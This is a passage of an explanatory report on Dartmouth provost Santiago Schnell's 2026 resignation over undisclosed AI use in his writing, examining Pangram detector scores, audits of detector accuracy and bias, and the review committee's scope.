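# The resignation of Dartmouth provost Santiago Schnell over undisclosed AI use in his writing

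## Who is Santiago Schnell, and what was Dartmouth doing with AI?

Santiago Schnell is a mathematical biologist who was provost of Dartmouth College, an Ivy League university in Hanover, New Hampshire, from July 2025 until October 2026. On October 28, Dartmouth President Sian Leah Beilock announced in *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) that he had resigned and was leaving the university. A five-member advisory committee had found that he used artificial intelligence (AI) to "meaningfully alter his writing" without the disclosures that his publishers required, and that he was not forthcoming about it. The committee's findings centered on an article in a chemistry journal and a Washington Post opinion column about students cheating with AI. Schnell has defended the column as his own thinking and said that he used the chatbot ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments," according to ABC News'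 *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026).

### What a provost does

In an American college, the provost ranks just below the president and runs the academic side. Dartmouth (2025), announcing Schnell's appointment, called the provost its chief academic and budget officer. Schnell oversaw the schools of medicine, engineering, business and graduate studies, and was to help set up a new school that joins the arts and sciences faculty with student affairs. The provost's staff also look after the curriculum, institutional policies and accreditation. According to Dartmouth's page *Office of the Provost*, the office is responsible for "overall academic excellence and integrity."

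That is why guidance on AI has tended to come from the provost. In August 2023, nine months after the public release of ChatGPT, Schnell's predecessor David Kotz wrote to the campus asking instructors to state in each syllabus what AI use they would allow. He told the student newspaper, The Dartmouth, that the college had chosen to avoid "blanket and broad policies" (*College encourages professors to establish GenAI guidelines*, 2023). Since July 2024, the default has been that students may not use generative AI for coursework unless the instructor expressly permits it. The rules vary from course to course, and students have found them hard to follow. In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, student Caroline Menna asked what she should do, and whether she would have to report herself for cheating, if she found sources for a paper with an AI tool and only later learned that the course barred it.

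A professor who omits an AI disclosure has a problem with the publisher and possibly with a dean. The omission is more serious for a provost, who heads the office that oversees the integrity rules for everyone else.

### Schnell's career

Schnell grew up in Caracas, Venezuela, and earned his first degree, in biology, at the Universidad Simón Bolívar. He completed a doctorate in mathematical biology at Oxford and stayed as a research fellow. In 2004 he moved to the United States as an assistant professor of informatics at Indiana University. The University of Michigan hired him in 2008, and he chaired its physiology department for four years. In 2021 he became dean of Notre Dame's College of Science, where he oversaw more than 550 faculty and staff. He has said that he discovered an aptitude for administration while serving as president of the Society for Mathematical Biology.

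His research is mostly about enzymes, the molecules that speed up chemical reactions in living things. Biochemists and pharmacologists use the Schnell-Mendoza equation, which he helped to develop, to measure how enzymes work. Researchers can also use his model of the polymerase chain reaction, the standard laboratory method for copying DNA, to calculate how many copying cycles an experiment needs. The chemistry article at the center of the 2026 review is about reaction acceleration, meaning how the speed of a reaction changes over time. This subject is close to his other research, in a field he had known for two decades.

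### Dartmouth's AI program

Dartmouth treats AI as part of its own history, and its AI website opens with the sentence "AI was founded at Dartmouth." John McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics there, coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant proposal, and the workshop he proposed met on campus in the summer of 1956. Others, including Alan Turing, had already worked on thinking machines, but the field took its name from the Dartmouth project.

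The current program owes much to James Dobson, an English professor who spent the academic year before Schnell's arrival as special adviser to the provost on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence at Dartmouth*, Dobson (2025) argued that the college was better placed than any other to become an "AI-native university." His 22 recommendations included more computing hardware, some teaching about AI in every degree program, and a corporate partnership with a major AI developer. He dated the report June 30, 2025, the day before Schnell took office, so Schnell inherited the plan.

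Schnell also inherited the faculty's doubts about AI. In May 2025 Dobson had surveyed about 700 faculty members and received 292 answers. He classed 10 to 15 percent of the faculty as early adopters, another 20 to 25 percent as cautious but open, and the remaining 60 percent or so as hesitant or skeptical and worried about what the technology would do to students' education. Nearly 60 percent of respondents did not use generative AI in their own research or creative work. Even so, about 60 percent thought it important for students to learn to use it effectively. The survey was the best evidence the college had, but the people who answered may not be typical of those who did not, and the three groups are Dobson's reading of the data.

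That fall the college set up a Faculty Leadership Group on Artificial Intelligence. Schnell introduced its 16 members in a letter, Dartmouth's *Meet the Faculty Leadership Group on AI* (2025). Their job was to advise deans and senior leaders on where AI could help the college and where "deliberate restraint" was needed. The members included Dobson and Susan Brison, a philosopher who teaches a course on the ethics of AI. In June 2026 the group published broad guidelines for teaching, in which it asked instructors to write a clear AI policy for every course, whether they allowed or banned the tools.

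On December 3, 2025, Dartmouth (2025) announced an agreement with Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The agreement would give all students, faculty and staff access to a version of Claude designed for universities. The college called itself the first in the Ivy League to launch AI "at institutional scale." The agreement was nonexclusive, and the campus kept its access to ChatGPT and other models. Schnell endorsed the deal, saying that AI "should strengthen, not short-circuit, human judgment and genuine learning." The accounts later mattered in his own case because the committee could read the logs of what he had typed into his Claude account.

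Many professors disliked the deal for two reasons. The first was that the partner was Anthropic. Authors had brought a class action accusing the company of infringing their copyright by downloading their publications to train Claude, and in September 2025 it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The Dartmouth's *College announces AI partnership with Anthropic* (2026) reports that more than 130 members of Dartmouth's arts and sciences faculty, including Beilock, had works in the suit. Katie Hornstein, an art historian, asked whether the company's conduct mirrored "the kind of dishonest practices that our academic honor code forbids." She thought the partnership sent students and faculty a mixed message.

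The other complaint was about how the administration had reached its decision. Matthew Garcia, a professor of Latin American studies, said that administrators had not honored shared governance, the principle that faculty and administration run the college together. Mary Coffey, another art historian, had heard from members of the leadership group that they were brought in after the decision and only helped shape the message. Her account is secondhand, and the members did not respond to the newspaper's questions. A college spokeswoman replied that Schnell had announced the partnership at a faculty meeting on November 10, where several professors gave their views. That was about three weeks before the public learned of it, but it does not really answer the complaint that faculty had no say. Schnell pointed to the May survey, which his office had run before work on the partnership began in earnest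 in July.

The deal also had supporters, including Sean Westwood, a government professor who does research with and about AI. He said it would be irresponsible to pretend that graduates' future jobs will not require AI. But the dispute continued, and at a panel on the agreement in 2026, faculty members interrupted Schnell to complain that the administration was pushing AI into classrooms over their objections. He assured them that nobody had to use it in teaching, and noted that Anthropic had settled and that no court had found it guilty. So when questions arose about Schnell's own writing, much of the faculty already knew him as the administrator who had brought Claude to Dartmouth.

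### What AI can do to a draft, and what a disclosure is

ChatGPT and Claude are large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. A user types a request, called a prompt, and can attach a draft. The model produces its answer piece by piece, each time calculating what is likely to come next given the request, any draft and the words so far. The same program can fix a comma or write a whole essay, depending largely on the request.

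Suppose a chemist has written, "The rate are changing fast at the start and this we can measure." If she asks an AI model only to check the grammar, she gets back something like "The rate changes fast at the start, and we can measure this," which is still her sentence. If she asks for a more polished version, she may get "The opening phase of the reaction exhibits rapid and readily measurable changes in rate," which keeps her idea but hardly any of her wording. If she asks for a paragraph on why the early phase of a reaction matters, the model supplies the claims as well as the wording, and she has to check whether the claims are true.

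In practice, writers move between these kinds of help. A writer may ask for grammar fixes, then for clarity, then for a stronger opening, and accept each change because it looks small, until little of the original wording is left. LLMs can also criticize an argument, debug code or draw a figure, and the prose may not show it. Vague descriptions make it hard to tell how much an LLM helped. Schnell told the student newspaper that he uses AI for "language refinement, copyediting, improving clarity and organization," among other things. Copyediting suggests grammar checking, but improving organization could mean anything from moving one paragraph to recasting the whole piece.

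An AI disclosure is an author's statement to a publisher or reader of which AI tools were used on a text and for what. Dobson's report contains a good example. He explained that he had sorted 85 written survey comments with ChatGPT, named the model, described the method and listed the keywords the model had chosen for each theme. A reader who distrusts that procedure knows exactly which results to discount. The committee that reviewed Schnell's writing put a disclosure of the opposite kind at the head of its own report, Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026). Its members had drafted the report without AI, and they had not relied on Pangram, an AI detector, to decide how much Schnell had used. (An AI detector is software that estimates whether a person or an LLM wrote a text.)

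Disclosing AI use is not an admission of wrongdoing. Some publishers permit AI help if the author discloses it, so the author breaks their rules only by failing to disclose it. Others restrict the use itself, and breaking those restrictions is still a violation even if the author discloses it.

### Events from August to October 2026

- **August 9:** The Washington Post published Schnell's column, "Universities are fighting AI cheating. But there's a deeper problem."
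- **August 26:** The news outlet Semafor reported that Pangram had rated the column "100% AI-written."
- **September 16:** The journal ChemSystemsChem published the chemistry article, of which Schnell was the sole author.
- **September 21:** The student newspaper reported a median Pangram score of 96 percent AI-written text across his 2026 articles and opinion pieces, in The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026).
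- **September 22:** Schnell wrote to Beilock that he had not checked the journal's updated instructions to authors. He did not think they required a disclosure in his case, but said that one "would have been the best approach."
- **September 25:** Beilock convened the committee and asked for answers by October 21.
- **September 29:** Some students and faculty were calling for Schnell's firing and complaining of a double standard in the college's AI policies, reported Palmer (2026), in *Dartmouth Provost’s ‘AI Dependency’ Sparks Backlash*.
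- **October 6:** Schnell told the journal that he had used ChatGPT on the article for language, code review and consistency checks.
- **October 27:** The committee delivered its report.
- **October 28:** Beilock announced the resignation and named the historian Matthew Delmont as interim provost.
- **October 29:** Dartmouth opened a conference on the 70th anniversary of the 1956 workshop, under the title "What Must Remain Human?"

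## What had Schnell said about AI cheating, and how did his own AI use come to light?

### The argument of the column

Schnell had been provost for 13 months when the Washington Post ran his column on August 9, 2026, under the headline "Universities are fighting AI cheating. But there's a deeper problem." He thought that policing AI left untouched the larger problem of what a degree certifies. In a passage that The Dartmouth quoted, he wrote that a degree should "distinguish what students can do independently from what they can ..."

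Ordinary transcripts do not distinguish what students can do on their own from what they can do with AI. Suppose two students earn an A in the same statistics course. One ran every analysis herself, and the other had an AI model run them, with the instructor's permission. Neither cheated, so even perfect enforcement would find nothing. But an employer who needs someone to catch an AI model's mistakes cannot tell from the transcripts which student to hire. Under Schnell's proposal, the college would certify the two abilities separately. It would still have to police AI to some extent, because it could vouch for students' independent ability only by testing them without AI.

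Schnell's proposal counted work done with AI as an accomplishment that a degree should record, provided that nobody mistakes it for unaided work. He was later accused of hypocrisy. Eli Moyse, a Dartmouth senior who studies government and creative writing, called for Schnell to be fired for using AI to produce a column about students cheating with AI. *AI for Me, but Not for Thee* (Warner, 2026) reported Moyse's argument and made a similar complaint in its title. Using ChatGPT does not by itself contradict Schnell's proposal, but Post readers saw only his byline, so they lacked the information he wanted degrees to give about students, which is what they had done alone and what they had done with AI.

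### Earlier statements on AI and education

Before August 2026, Schnell had spoken about AI mostly as the administrator in charge of introducing it. His warning in December 2025 that AI should not short-circuit learning was similar to the worry in the column. A month earlier, in the letter on Dartmouth's website that introduced the faculty leadership group, he had asked professors to tell the group about work they were already doing with AI or "in response to changes brought by AI." He wrote that it was his job to make sure that "all of your perspectives are represented in this work," a promise to both skeptics and enthusiasts on a faculty that Dobson had found divided.

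On January 30, 2026, Schnell gave an interview to EWTN, a Catholic television network. In his notice of the interview, *Santiago Schnell on EWTN News*, Schnell (2026) described its subject as his "moral obligation" to leave Notre Dame and serve at an Ivy League school "to protect higher education." The notice does not mention AI, so it is poor evidence of his views on cheating, but it shows that he was presenting his move to Dartmouth in moral terms months before anyone publicly questioned his writing.

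Schnell's position was also close to the president's. In a September 2026 essay in The Atlantic, "Why I Want More AI at Dartmouth," Beilock argued that universities should guide students to use AI tools productively. Warner called her stance "very sensible" and thought it might leave Schnell on solid ground, though he declined to predict the outcome.

### Semafor's test of guest columns

A dispute over another column led Semafor to Schnell's. On August 25, a debate broke out over a Wall Street Journal piece that the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller had used AI to write. The piece criticized Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interventions in the bond markets. Druckenmiller told the news outlet NOTUS that he now writes everything with AI, for the same reason that he uses a calculator for math. Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion page, defended him, saying that what matters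 is whether a piece reflects "an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it.

The next day, Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reported that Semafor had used Pangram to check 310 guest pieces published over the previous month in the Journal, the Post and the New York Times. The detector labeled 10 of them, about 3 percent, as at least 80 percent AI-written, and another 40 as partly AI-written. Schnell's column was among the 10, with a score of 100 percent.

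The Floating Continent's *Credit Where Credit is Due* (2026), a blog post about the case, reports 50 articles that "appeared to be written by LLMs." That figure adds the 10 and the 40 together, so it counts a column with a few suspect paragraphs the same as one that Pangram flagged from beginning to end.

Pangram also flagged a Times essay by Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, who did not respond to Semafor's request for comment. It rated 11 other guest pieces in the Times as partly AI-written, and 17 in the Post as wholly or partly AI-written. Even so, Albergotti was surprised by how little AI writing turned up. He guessed that most guest authors avoid it because LLMs write poorly, and perhaps also for fear of embarrassment.

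The Times prohibits AI in developing and drafting guest essays, and the Post requires guest writers to confirm that they did not use AI to create or manipulate their submissions. Gigot's standard at the Journal was much looser. Had Schnell published there, he could have answered Semafor just by saying that the argument was his own.

Schnell told Semafor that he had written the essay "based on my own thinking" and had then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He added that the piece "went through multiple rounds of edits by the Post" and that there was evidence that AI detectors "are biased against non-native English speakers, such as myself."

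His remark about refining arguments is an admission as well as a defense. Refining an argument can mean tightening a sentence or finding a better reason, and he did not say which he meant. The Post's editing may explain why the printed column differed from what he sent in, but it would explain a score of 100 percent only if the editors had used AI themselves or happened to write in a way that Pangram mistakes for AI. Albergotti cites Stanford research that supports Schnell's point about non-native speakers, suggesting that detectors sometimes wrongly flag their writing. That point would be a stronger defense if Schnell had used no AI at all. He had already said that he used ChatGPT, so the remaining dispute was over how much of the column it had written.

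### The student newspaper's investigation

One column might have been an exception, so two student reporters, Alex Klee and Isabela Pierry, ran more of Schnell's work through Pangram, which a University of Chicago audit had rated highly. They tested publications from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and The Dartmouth published their results on September 21. The nine publications from 2026 had a median score of 96 percent "AI-written." According to Palmer, these nine included the Post column and two academic papers about mathematics.

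The median is the middle score, which for nine pieces is the fifth-highest. At least five of the nine therefore scored 96 percent or more, but the other four could have scored anything up to 96. For example, the invented scores 100, 100, 100, 98, 96, 90, 60, 20 and 0 have a median of 96 but an average of about 74, and the 0 would mean the detector found no AI text in that piece.

Some later reports were less clear that the 96 percent figure was a median. Palmer wrote that Pangram had found Schnell's work to be 96 percent AI-written "across the nine professional articles," which reads like a share of all their text. The Floating Continent went further and described all nine as "almost entirely generated by an LLM." Either statement could be true, but the median shows only that most of the pieces scored very high. That is enough to show that the column's result was not a one-off.

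The nine pieces were also only part of what Schnell had written as provost. The committee's report to Dartmouth's president counted at least 30 writings since July 2025, a longer period than the newspaper's count covered. The newspaper's median applies only to his 2026 publications, not to everything he wrote as provost.

The reporters' comparison with his older work bears more directly on Schnell's defense. ABC News reports that Pangram rated his writing from before ChatGPT's release as human but found high rates of AI use in his recent writing. Schnell was a non-native English speaker in both 2015 and 2026, so if Pangram were misclassifying his English as AI-written, it should have flagged the older work too. The comparison is imperfect, because an old scientific paper, perhaps with several co-authors, is hard to compare with a newspaper column, and a writer's style can change over the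 years. But these differences would need to have a large effect to move a typical score from human to 96 percent AI, and Schnell himself gave a simpler explanation when he said that he used ChatGPT.

### Schnell's emails to the newspaper

Schnell emailed the newspaper a statement on September 18, three days before the article appeared. He said he used AI for "making writing processes more efficient," as well as for language help and copyediting. He distinguished that help from the intellectual work. In a passage that The Floating Continent reproduces, he said he developed the ideas and arguments, did the research, determined the structure, prepared drafts and decided "what appears in the final text."

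Schnell also told the newspaper that LLMs in general were "assistive tools" that did not design his research, guarantee that its results were valid or "substitute for my research, intellectual judgment or authorship." He rejected Semafor's result, and Palmer quotes him as saying that it "is not accurate" to call the Post essay "100% AI-written."

The reporters then ran the September 18 email through Pangram, and it too scored 100 percent. When they asked Schnell about this, he said he "developed the substance and wrote a draft," then used an AI tool "to assist with language and clarity." By his account, he accepted several of its suggestions, including reworded sentences, then read the email through, made minor changes and sent it. "I am fully responsible for any text under my signature," he added.

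In this follow-up, Schnell describes his method step by step, which he had not done in his reply to Semafor. His account largely explains the score, because he used the AI tool near the end of writing the email and changed little afterward. As with the chemist's polished sentence, Schnell could be right that the substance was his while Pangram was right about the phrasing. The disagreement over "100% AI-written" is partly about what it means to write something.

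If Schnell accepted only "several suggestions," some of his original sentences should have survived, so a score of 100 percent is higher than one would expect. Either the tool changed more than his description implies, or Pangram classified some of his own sentences as AI-written.

Schnell was not unusual in drafting an email with AI. Palmer cites a 2026 survey by Inside Higher Ed in which 65 percent of chief academic officers said they used AI to draft communications to faculty, staff or students. But Schnell was answering reporters who were asking how much of his writing was his own, and by letting AI reword his reply, he gave them another example of the AI use they were asking about.

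Warner accepted that Schnell was responsible for the email but denied that he had written it. He argued that Schnell had at best replaced writing with "AI-assisted text generation," and that the scores of 100 percent suggested he may have gone further, toward full automation. The scores don't support that inference, because an email could score 100 percent whether an LLM produced it from a one-line request or reworded a full draft.

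The Floating Continent objected to the way Schnell tied authorship to responsibility. In the blog's reading, he was implying that nobody should care how much of a text he wrote as long as he was willing to sign it. The blog drew a comparison with software. A programmer writes code in a language such as C, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions the processor can run. The programmer should take full responsibility for any faults in the result, but nobody calls her the author of the compiler's instructions. When something breaks, it helps to know which part she wrote and which part the machine produced.

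The comparison works against Schnell's suggestion that a signature settles the matter, but it also helps him a little, because people credit the programmer with the program. It is imperfect, though, because a working compiler preserves what the programmer meant, while an LLM asked to improve a draft may add or change a claim. To judge how far the ideas in the column and the email were Schnell's, one would therefore have to compare the finished texts with his drafts or read his instructions to the AI tool, but Pangram had only the finished texts.

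## How much do the detector scores prove?

A high Pangram score is good evidence that an LLM produced much of a text's wording, but weak evidence about who supplied the ideas. Pangram very rarely labels purely human writing as AI-written, but it often gives that label to human drafts that an LLM has reworded. Schnell said he had used AI in roughly that way.

### How Pangram arrives at a percentage

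Early AI detectors measured how predictable a text was by calculating how likely an LLM would have been to choose each word. They labeled the text AI-written if its words were consistently likely. This method fails on plain or formulaic human writing and on famous documents. Pangram notes in an explanation of its own method that such detectors tend to classify the Declaration of Independence as AI-written, because the text appears so often in LLM training data that all its words are predictable.

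Pangram is a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, and its developers train it to tell human style from AI style. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes the training. The developers started with about 28 million human-written documents, all from 2021 or earlier, so that hardly any AI text could be among them. They then had LLMs write counterparts to some of these documents. For a human restaurant review, for example, an LLM would write a review of the same restaurant. The counterparts match the originals in topic and length, so the network has to learn differences in style. Next, the developers ran the partly trained network over more human documents, had LLMs write counterparts to the ones it wrongly labeled as AI, and trained it again. This last step reduces false positives, which are human-written texts that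 a detector labels as AI-written.

Pangram splits a text into segments and scores each one from 0 to 1 for its level of AI involvement. In the May 2026 version, described in *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), a segment counts as human up to 0.25, lightly AI-assisted up to 0.5, moderately AI-assisted up to 0.75, and AI above that. The percentage that people quote is a share of the text, so a 10-page paper with a score of 30 percent has about three pages of AI-like writing, according to Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026).

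Suppose Pangram divides a 1,000-word column into five equal segments and scores each 0.8. All five fall in the AI band, so Pangram reports the column as 100 percent AI-written, although no segment reached the maximum score. The figure does not mean that the detector is 100 percent certain, or that an LLM chose every word. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the detector works only down to stretches of about 75 words and cannot separate human from AI sentences within them. An email that scored 100 percent could therefore still contain a few sentences Schnell wrote himself.

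Emi and colleagues add that text in the top category usually comes straight from an AI model, but may also be a human draft so heavily rewritten that AI is "the primary author." The company's customer guide is less careful, saying that a high percentage usually means the writer typed in a prompt and copied the output with some editing. Schnell's description of his email fits Emi and colleagues' account better than the guide's.

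It is unclear whether Pangram 3 or Pangram 4 produced Schnell's scores. The company released version 4 in the summer of 2026 and kept version 3 available until September 30, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, so both were in use when Semafor and the student reporters ran their tests.

### The University of Chicago audit

The student newspaper said Pangram had a "near-zero error rate." The phrase goes back to *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit by University of Chicago researchers Jabarian and Imas. They collected 1,992 passages written by people before 2020. About half were excerpts from old novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews. Four LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The researchers then ran all the passages through three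 commercial detectors and a free one, RoBERTa.

A detector gives a text a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which the text counts as AI-written. A higher cutoff wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text. The results below use a cutoff of 0.5.

| Detector | Human passages labeled AI | AI passages missed (range across the four LLMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
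| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed few AI passages, but only because it labeled nearly everything as AI. GPTZero missed fewer AI passages than Pangram for three of the four LLMs, so Pangram's advantage was that it rarely labeled human writing as AI. Even at a very loose cutoff of 0.1, Pangram mislabeled only 0.1 percent of the human passages.

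Pangram did slightly worse on passages under 50 words, where its false-positive rate reached 2.5 percent for restaurant reviews. A newspaper column is much longer than that, but an email may not be. Jabarian and Imas also disguised the AI passages with StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to get past detectors. Pangram still detected nearly all of the longer disguised passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories.

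Finding no errors in 1,992 passages does not prove that the true error rate is zero, because a detector with a 0.15 percent error rate would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making none. But later tests also found no false positives. The research group Epoch AI tested Pangram 3.3.2 in 2026 on 495 passages by established writers and scientists. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 human documents, although one of the authors works for Pangram.

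These tests mostly used human writing from before LLMs were common. The Floating Continent argues that people now read so much AI text that its habits may creep into their own writing. Old passages can't show whether that is happening, and results from newer ones are hard to interpret. Four researchers at Notre Dame, where Schnell used to be a dean, ran Pangram 3.2 on the abstracts of published papers. It flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 14.9 percent of those from 2023 to 2025 (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*). Some of the recent authors presumably used AI, but others may have been wrongly flagged, and nobody can say how many. The rate was 2.1 percent in chemistry and 26.6 percent in theology, so a flag warrants more caution in some fields than in others.

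The audit's biggest limitation for the Schnell case is that Jabarian and Imas tested only passages written entirely by a human or by an LLM, not human drafts that an LLM had edited. They say that a detector able to identify the stage at which a writer used an LLM would be a much anticipated advance.

### False positives among 310 columns

The worst case for Pangram would be that people wrote all 310 guest columns in Semafor's sample without AI. The expected number of false flags would then be 310 times the false-positive rate.

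| Assumed false-positive rate | Expected mistaken flags among 310 columns |
|---|---|
| 0% (the audit, at a cutoff of 0.5) | 0 |
| 0.01% (the company's figure, given to Semafor) | 0.03 |
| 0.08% (the audit's news articles, at a cutoff tuned to news) | 0.25 |
| 1% (for comparison) | 3.1 |

Pangram labeled 10 columns as at least 80 percent AI-written. At the audited false positive rates, one would expect all 10 flags to be correct. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, about three would be mistakes, leaving seven to explain. The chance of getting 10 or more flags through error alone at that rate would be less than 1 in 500.

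So the newspapers almost certainly published some AI-written columns, but this result doesn't show which ones. If the rate were 1 percent, an editor who confronted all 10 people would falsely accuse about three of them on average.

The same arithmetic does not work for the nine publications that the student reporters tested. A detector that misjudges one person's style will probably misjudge it again, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. Multiplying a tiny error rate by itself nine times would show that a mistake is almost impossible only if they were.

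### Whose words, and whose ideas?

Schnell's defense was that the thinking was his. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which Pangram supported with research credits, showed that Pangram cannot test that. The paper defines a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including the claims and the organization, and its prose as the words used to say it. The researchers then created documents whose ideas and prose came from different sources.

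In one experiment, LLMs wrote documents from full outlines of human writing, with instructions to add nothing. Pangram 4 flagged 92 percent of them. In another, people wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-generated stories, and Pangram flagged only 8 percent. Pangram was detecting whether a person or an LLM had worded the text, almost regardless of which had planned it.

Rajendhran and colleagues also built IdeaLens, a detector for AI-generated ideas. It reduces a document to an outline before judging it, which removes most of the original wording. It flagged only 7 percent of the documents that AI had written from full human outlines. It flagged 68 percent of the stories that people had written from AI outlines, missing about a third. When they ran it on Druckenmiller's Wall Street Journal column, it classified the ideas as AI-generated, contrary to Gigot's defense. They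 stress that this is a prediction and not direct evidence of how he wrote the piece.

General-purpose AI models can now judge the origins of both prose and ideas too. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 a sample of 860 documents with no special training for the task, and it correctly identified the origin of the prose 94 percent of the time and of the ideas 97 percent. The researchers could sort the origins of these documents into clear categories, but Schnell's column may not fit one. He said that ChatGPT refined "a few arguments," and if it supplied some of the reasoning, the ideas came from both him and ChatGPT. IdeaLens handles such cases poorly because it gives the whole document a single label.

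### Detecting AI editing

Schnell says he wrote drafts and then used AI on them, so it matters how much AI editing sets off a detector. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that Pangram 3 uses to estimate how much an LLM has edited a text. The paper found that AI-edited text can be distinguished both from human writing and from text that an LLM wrote from scratch.

Pangram often flags human writing that an LLM has edited. In one set of human essays that Rajendhran and colleagues examined, Pangram 4 flagged 54.6 percent after an LLM made minor corrections and 94.3 percent after a rewrite that kept the original content. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to improve the prose of published abstracts and make at least some changes, so the edits went beyond grammar. Pangram 3.2 flagged 64 percent of the older abstracts and 80 percent of the recent ones. They counted any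 score of 0.5 or more as a flag, so their figures do not show how often Pangram would score a polished draft as 100 percent AI-written.

AI editing may affect style differently from AI writing, not just less strongly. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared measurable features of style in about 45,000 human and AI-generated texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. Text written entirely by an LLM had a more varied vocabulary than human text and used words more evenly. Editing raised the variety only a little and made word use less even. By these measures, edited text was fairly easy to tell from fully AI-generated text but hard to tell from human writing.

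A single percentage also doesn't show where the changes are. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a method that estimates AI editing word by word, then multiplies the share of the text the AI changed by how heavily it changed those parts. A column would score 0.2 if an LLM rewrote a quarter of it at an intensity of 0.8, or if it edited every sentence at an intensity of 0.2, although the author would lose whole paragraphs in the first case and perhaps a few words per sentence in the second.

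This kind of breakdown would test what Schnell told Semafor better than an overall score does. If ChatGPT refined a few arguments and checked the grammar, the heavy changes should appear in only a few places. A score of 100 percent suggests rewording throughout, although the essay results show that even light corrections can cause a text to be flagged.

### Non-native English writers

The bias against non-native speakers that Schnell raised with Semafor was a serious problem in 2023. Stanford researchers ran several detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and found them consistently biased against the writers. Emi and Spero think simple language may have been the reason. Learners with a limited vocabulary tend to choose common words, and a detector that looks for predictable words will mistake their writing for AI text. GPTZero declared the problem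 outdated later that year, but Emi and Spero measured a false-positive rate of 7.7 percent for its updated model on the same essays.

Pangram does not rely on how predictable a text is, and in its own tests the bias against non-native English writers has nearly disappeared. Emi and Spero report no false positives on the 91 TOEFL essays or on 3,907 essays by school students learning English. On 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities, they report a false positive rate of 0.09 percent, or about five essays. In 2026, Masrour and colleagues again reported no false positives on the TOEFL set.

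These are all the company's own figures. Masrour and colleagues warn that outsiders should not trust a public benchmark as a current measure, because developers can easily train on it. They also list fewer false positives on non-native writing among the improvements in version 3.3, so earlier versions must have made some. The Chicago audit and Epoch AI's test did not report separate results for non-native writers. Schnell has an Oxford doctorate and has published in English for two decades, so learners' essays are a poor comparison for his writing. His own older work, which Pangram rated as human, is a closer one.

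Non-native writers also have more reason than others to ask an LLM to polish their prose, and a detector may flag the result even when the ideas are entirely theirs and the rules allow the help. Karr and colleagues make this point about students who use AI for translation or clarity. In such cases the detector is right about the wording, but it is unjust to treat its score as proof of cheating.

### Objections to detectors as evidence

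Karr and colleagues conclude that a score should never be the only evidence of misconduct. They want institutions to look at drafts, revision histories, disclosures and the author's own explanation. Ambuj Tewari, a statistician at the University of Michigan, argues that institutions cannot enforce rules on AI writing with detection tools alone, because they will never be perfect. Universities have had problems with earlier products, and Emi and Spero cite Vanderbilt University's 2023 complaint that Turnitin's detector produced too many false positives for use in plagiarism cases.

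Part of the objection to detectors is that they can get the wrong people punished. After Karr and colleagues put their AI-rewritten abstracts through a humanizer called Undetectable AI, Pangram detected fewer than 4 percent of them. It did far better in the Chicago audit, which used a different humanizer and an earlier version of Pangram. The company says Pangram 4 detects nearly 99 percent of humanized text. But Epoch AI found that even without a humanizer, Pangram 3.3.2 missed 10 percent of passages in which an LLM imitated a particular author, and 25 percent of the scientific ones. A low score therefore does not prove that a writer didn't use AI, and a writer who openly polishes a draft with ChatGPT may be more likely to be caught than one who hides their AI use.

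Developers of these tools accept much of this. Pangram calls its score "a diagnostic tool" and suggests that a score above 60 percent often warrants a conversation with the writer. Rajendhran and colleagues say nobody should treat their detectors' predictions as conclusive on their own. Human readers can be a useful check. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports that when five people who often used LLMs for writing voted on whether articles were AI-generated, their vote was wrong on only 1 of 300.

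The student reporters had something like the conversation that Pangram recommends, and Schnell confirmed that he used AI. The blog The Floating Continent says his confirmation makes the possible bias against non-native speakers irrelevant, but agrees that a Pangram flag is not definitive proof.

The blog is right that Schnell's admission removes most of the doubt about whether he used AI, but the detectors could still be wrong about how much he used it.

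## How did the committee investigate, and what could it not see?

The committee that Beilock convened on September 25, 2026 could learn more than an AI detector could show, because it could read some of what Schnell had typed to an AI model. It had the logs of the Claude account that Dartmouth gave him, some of his emails and his college laptop. But Schnell did not hand over logs from his personal AI accounts, and the committee had time to examine only some of his writings. Its findings about particular texts are therefore much stronger than its findings about how he usually wrote.

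### The five members

| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| David Kotz (chair) | Professor of computer science at Dartmouth and former provost |
| Hany Farid | Professor of computer science at Dartmouth |
| Odette Harris | Dartmouth trustee and professor of spinal cord injury medicine at Stanford |
| Peter Orner | Professor of English and creative writing at Dartmouth, and director of creative writing |
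| Lindsay Whaley | Professor of classics and linguistics at Dartmouth, and chair of linguistics |

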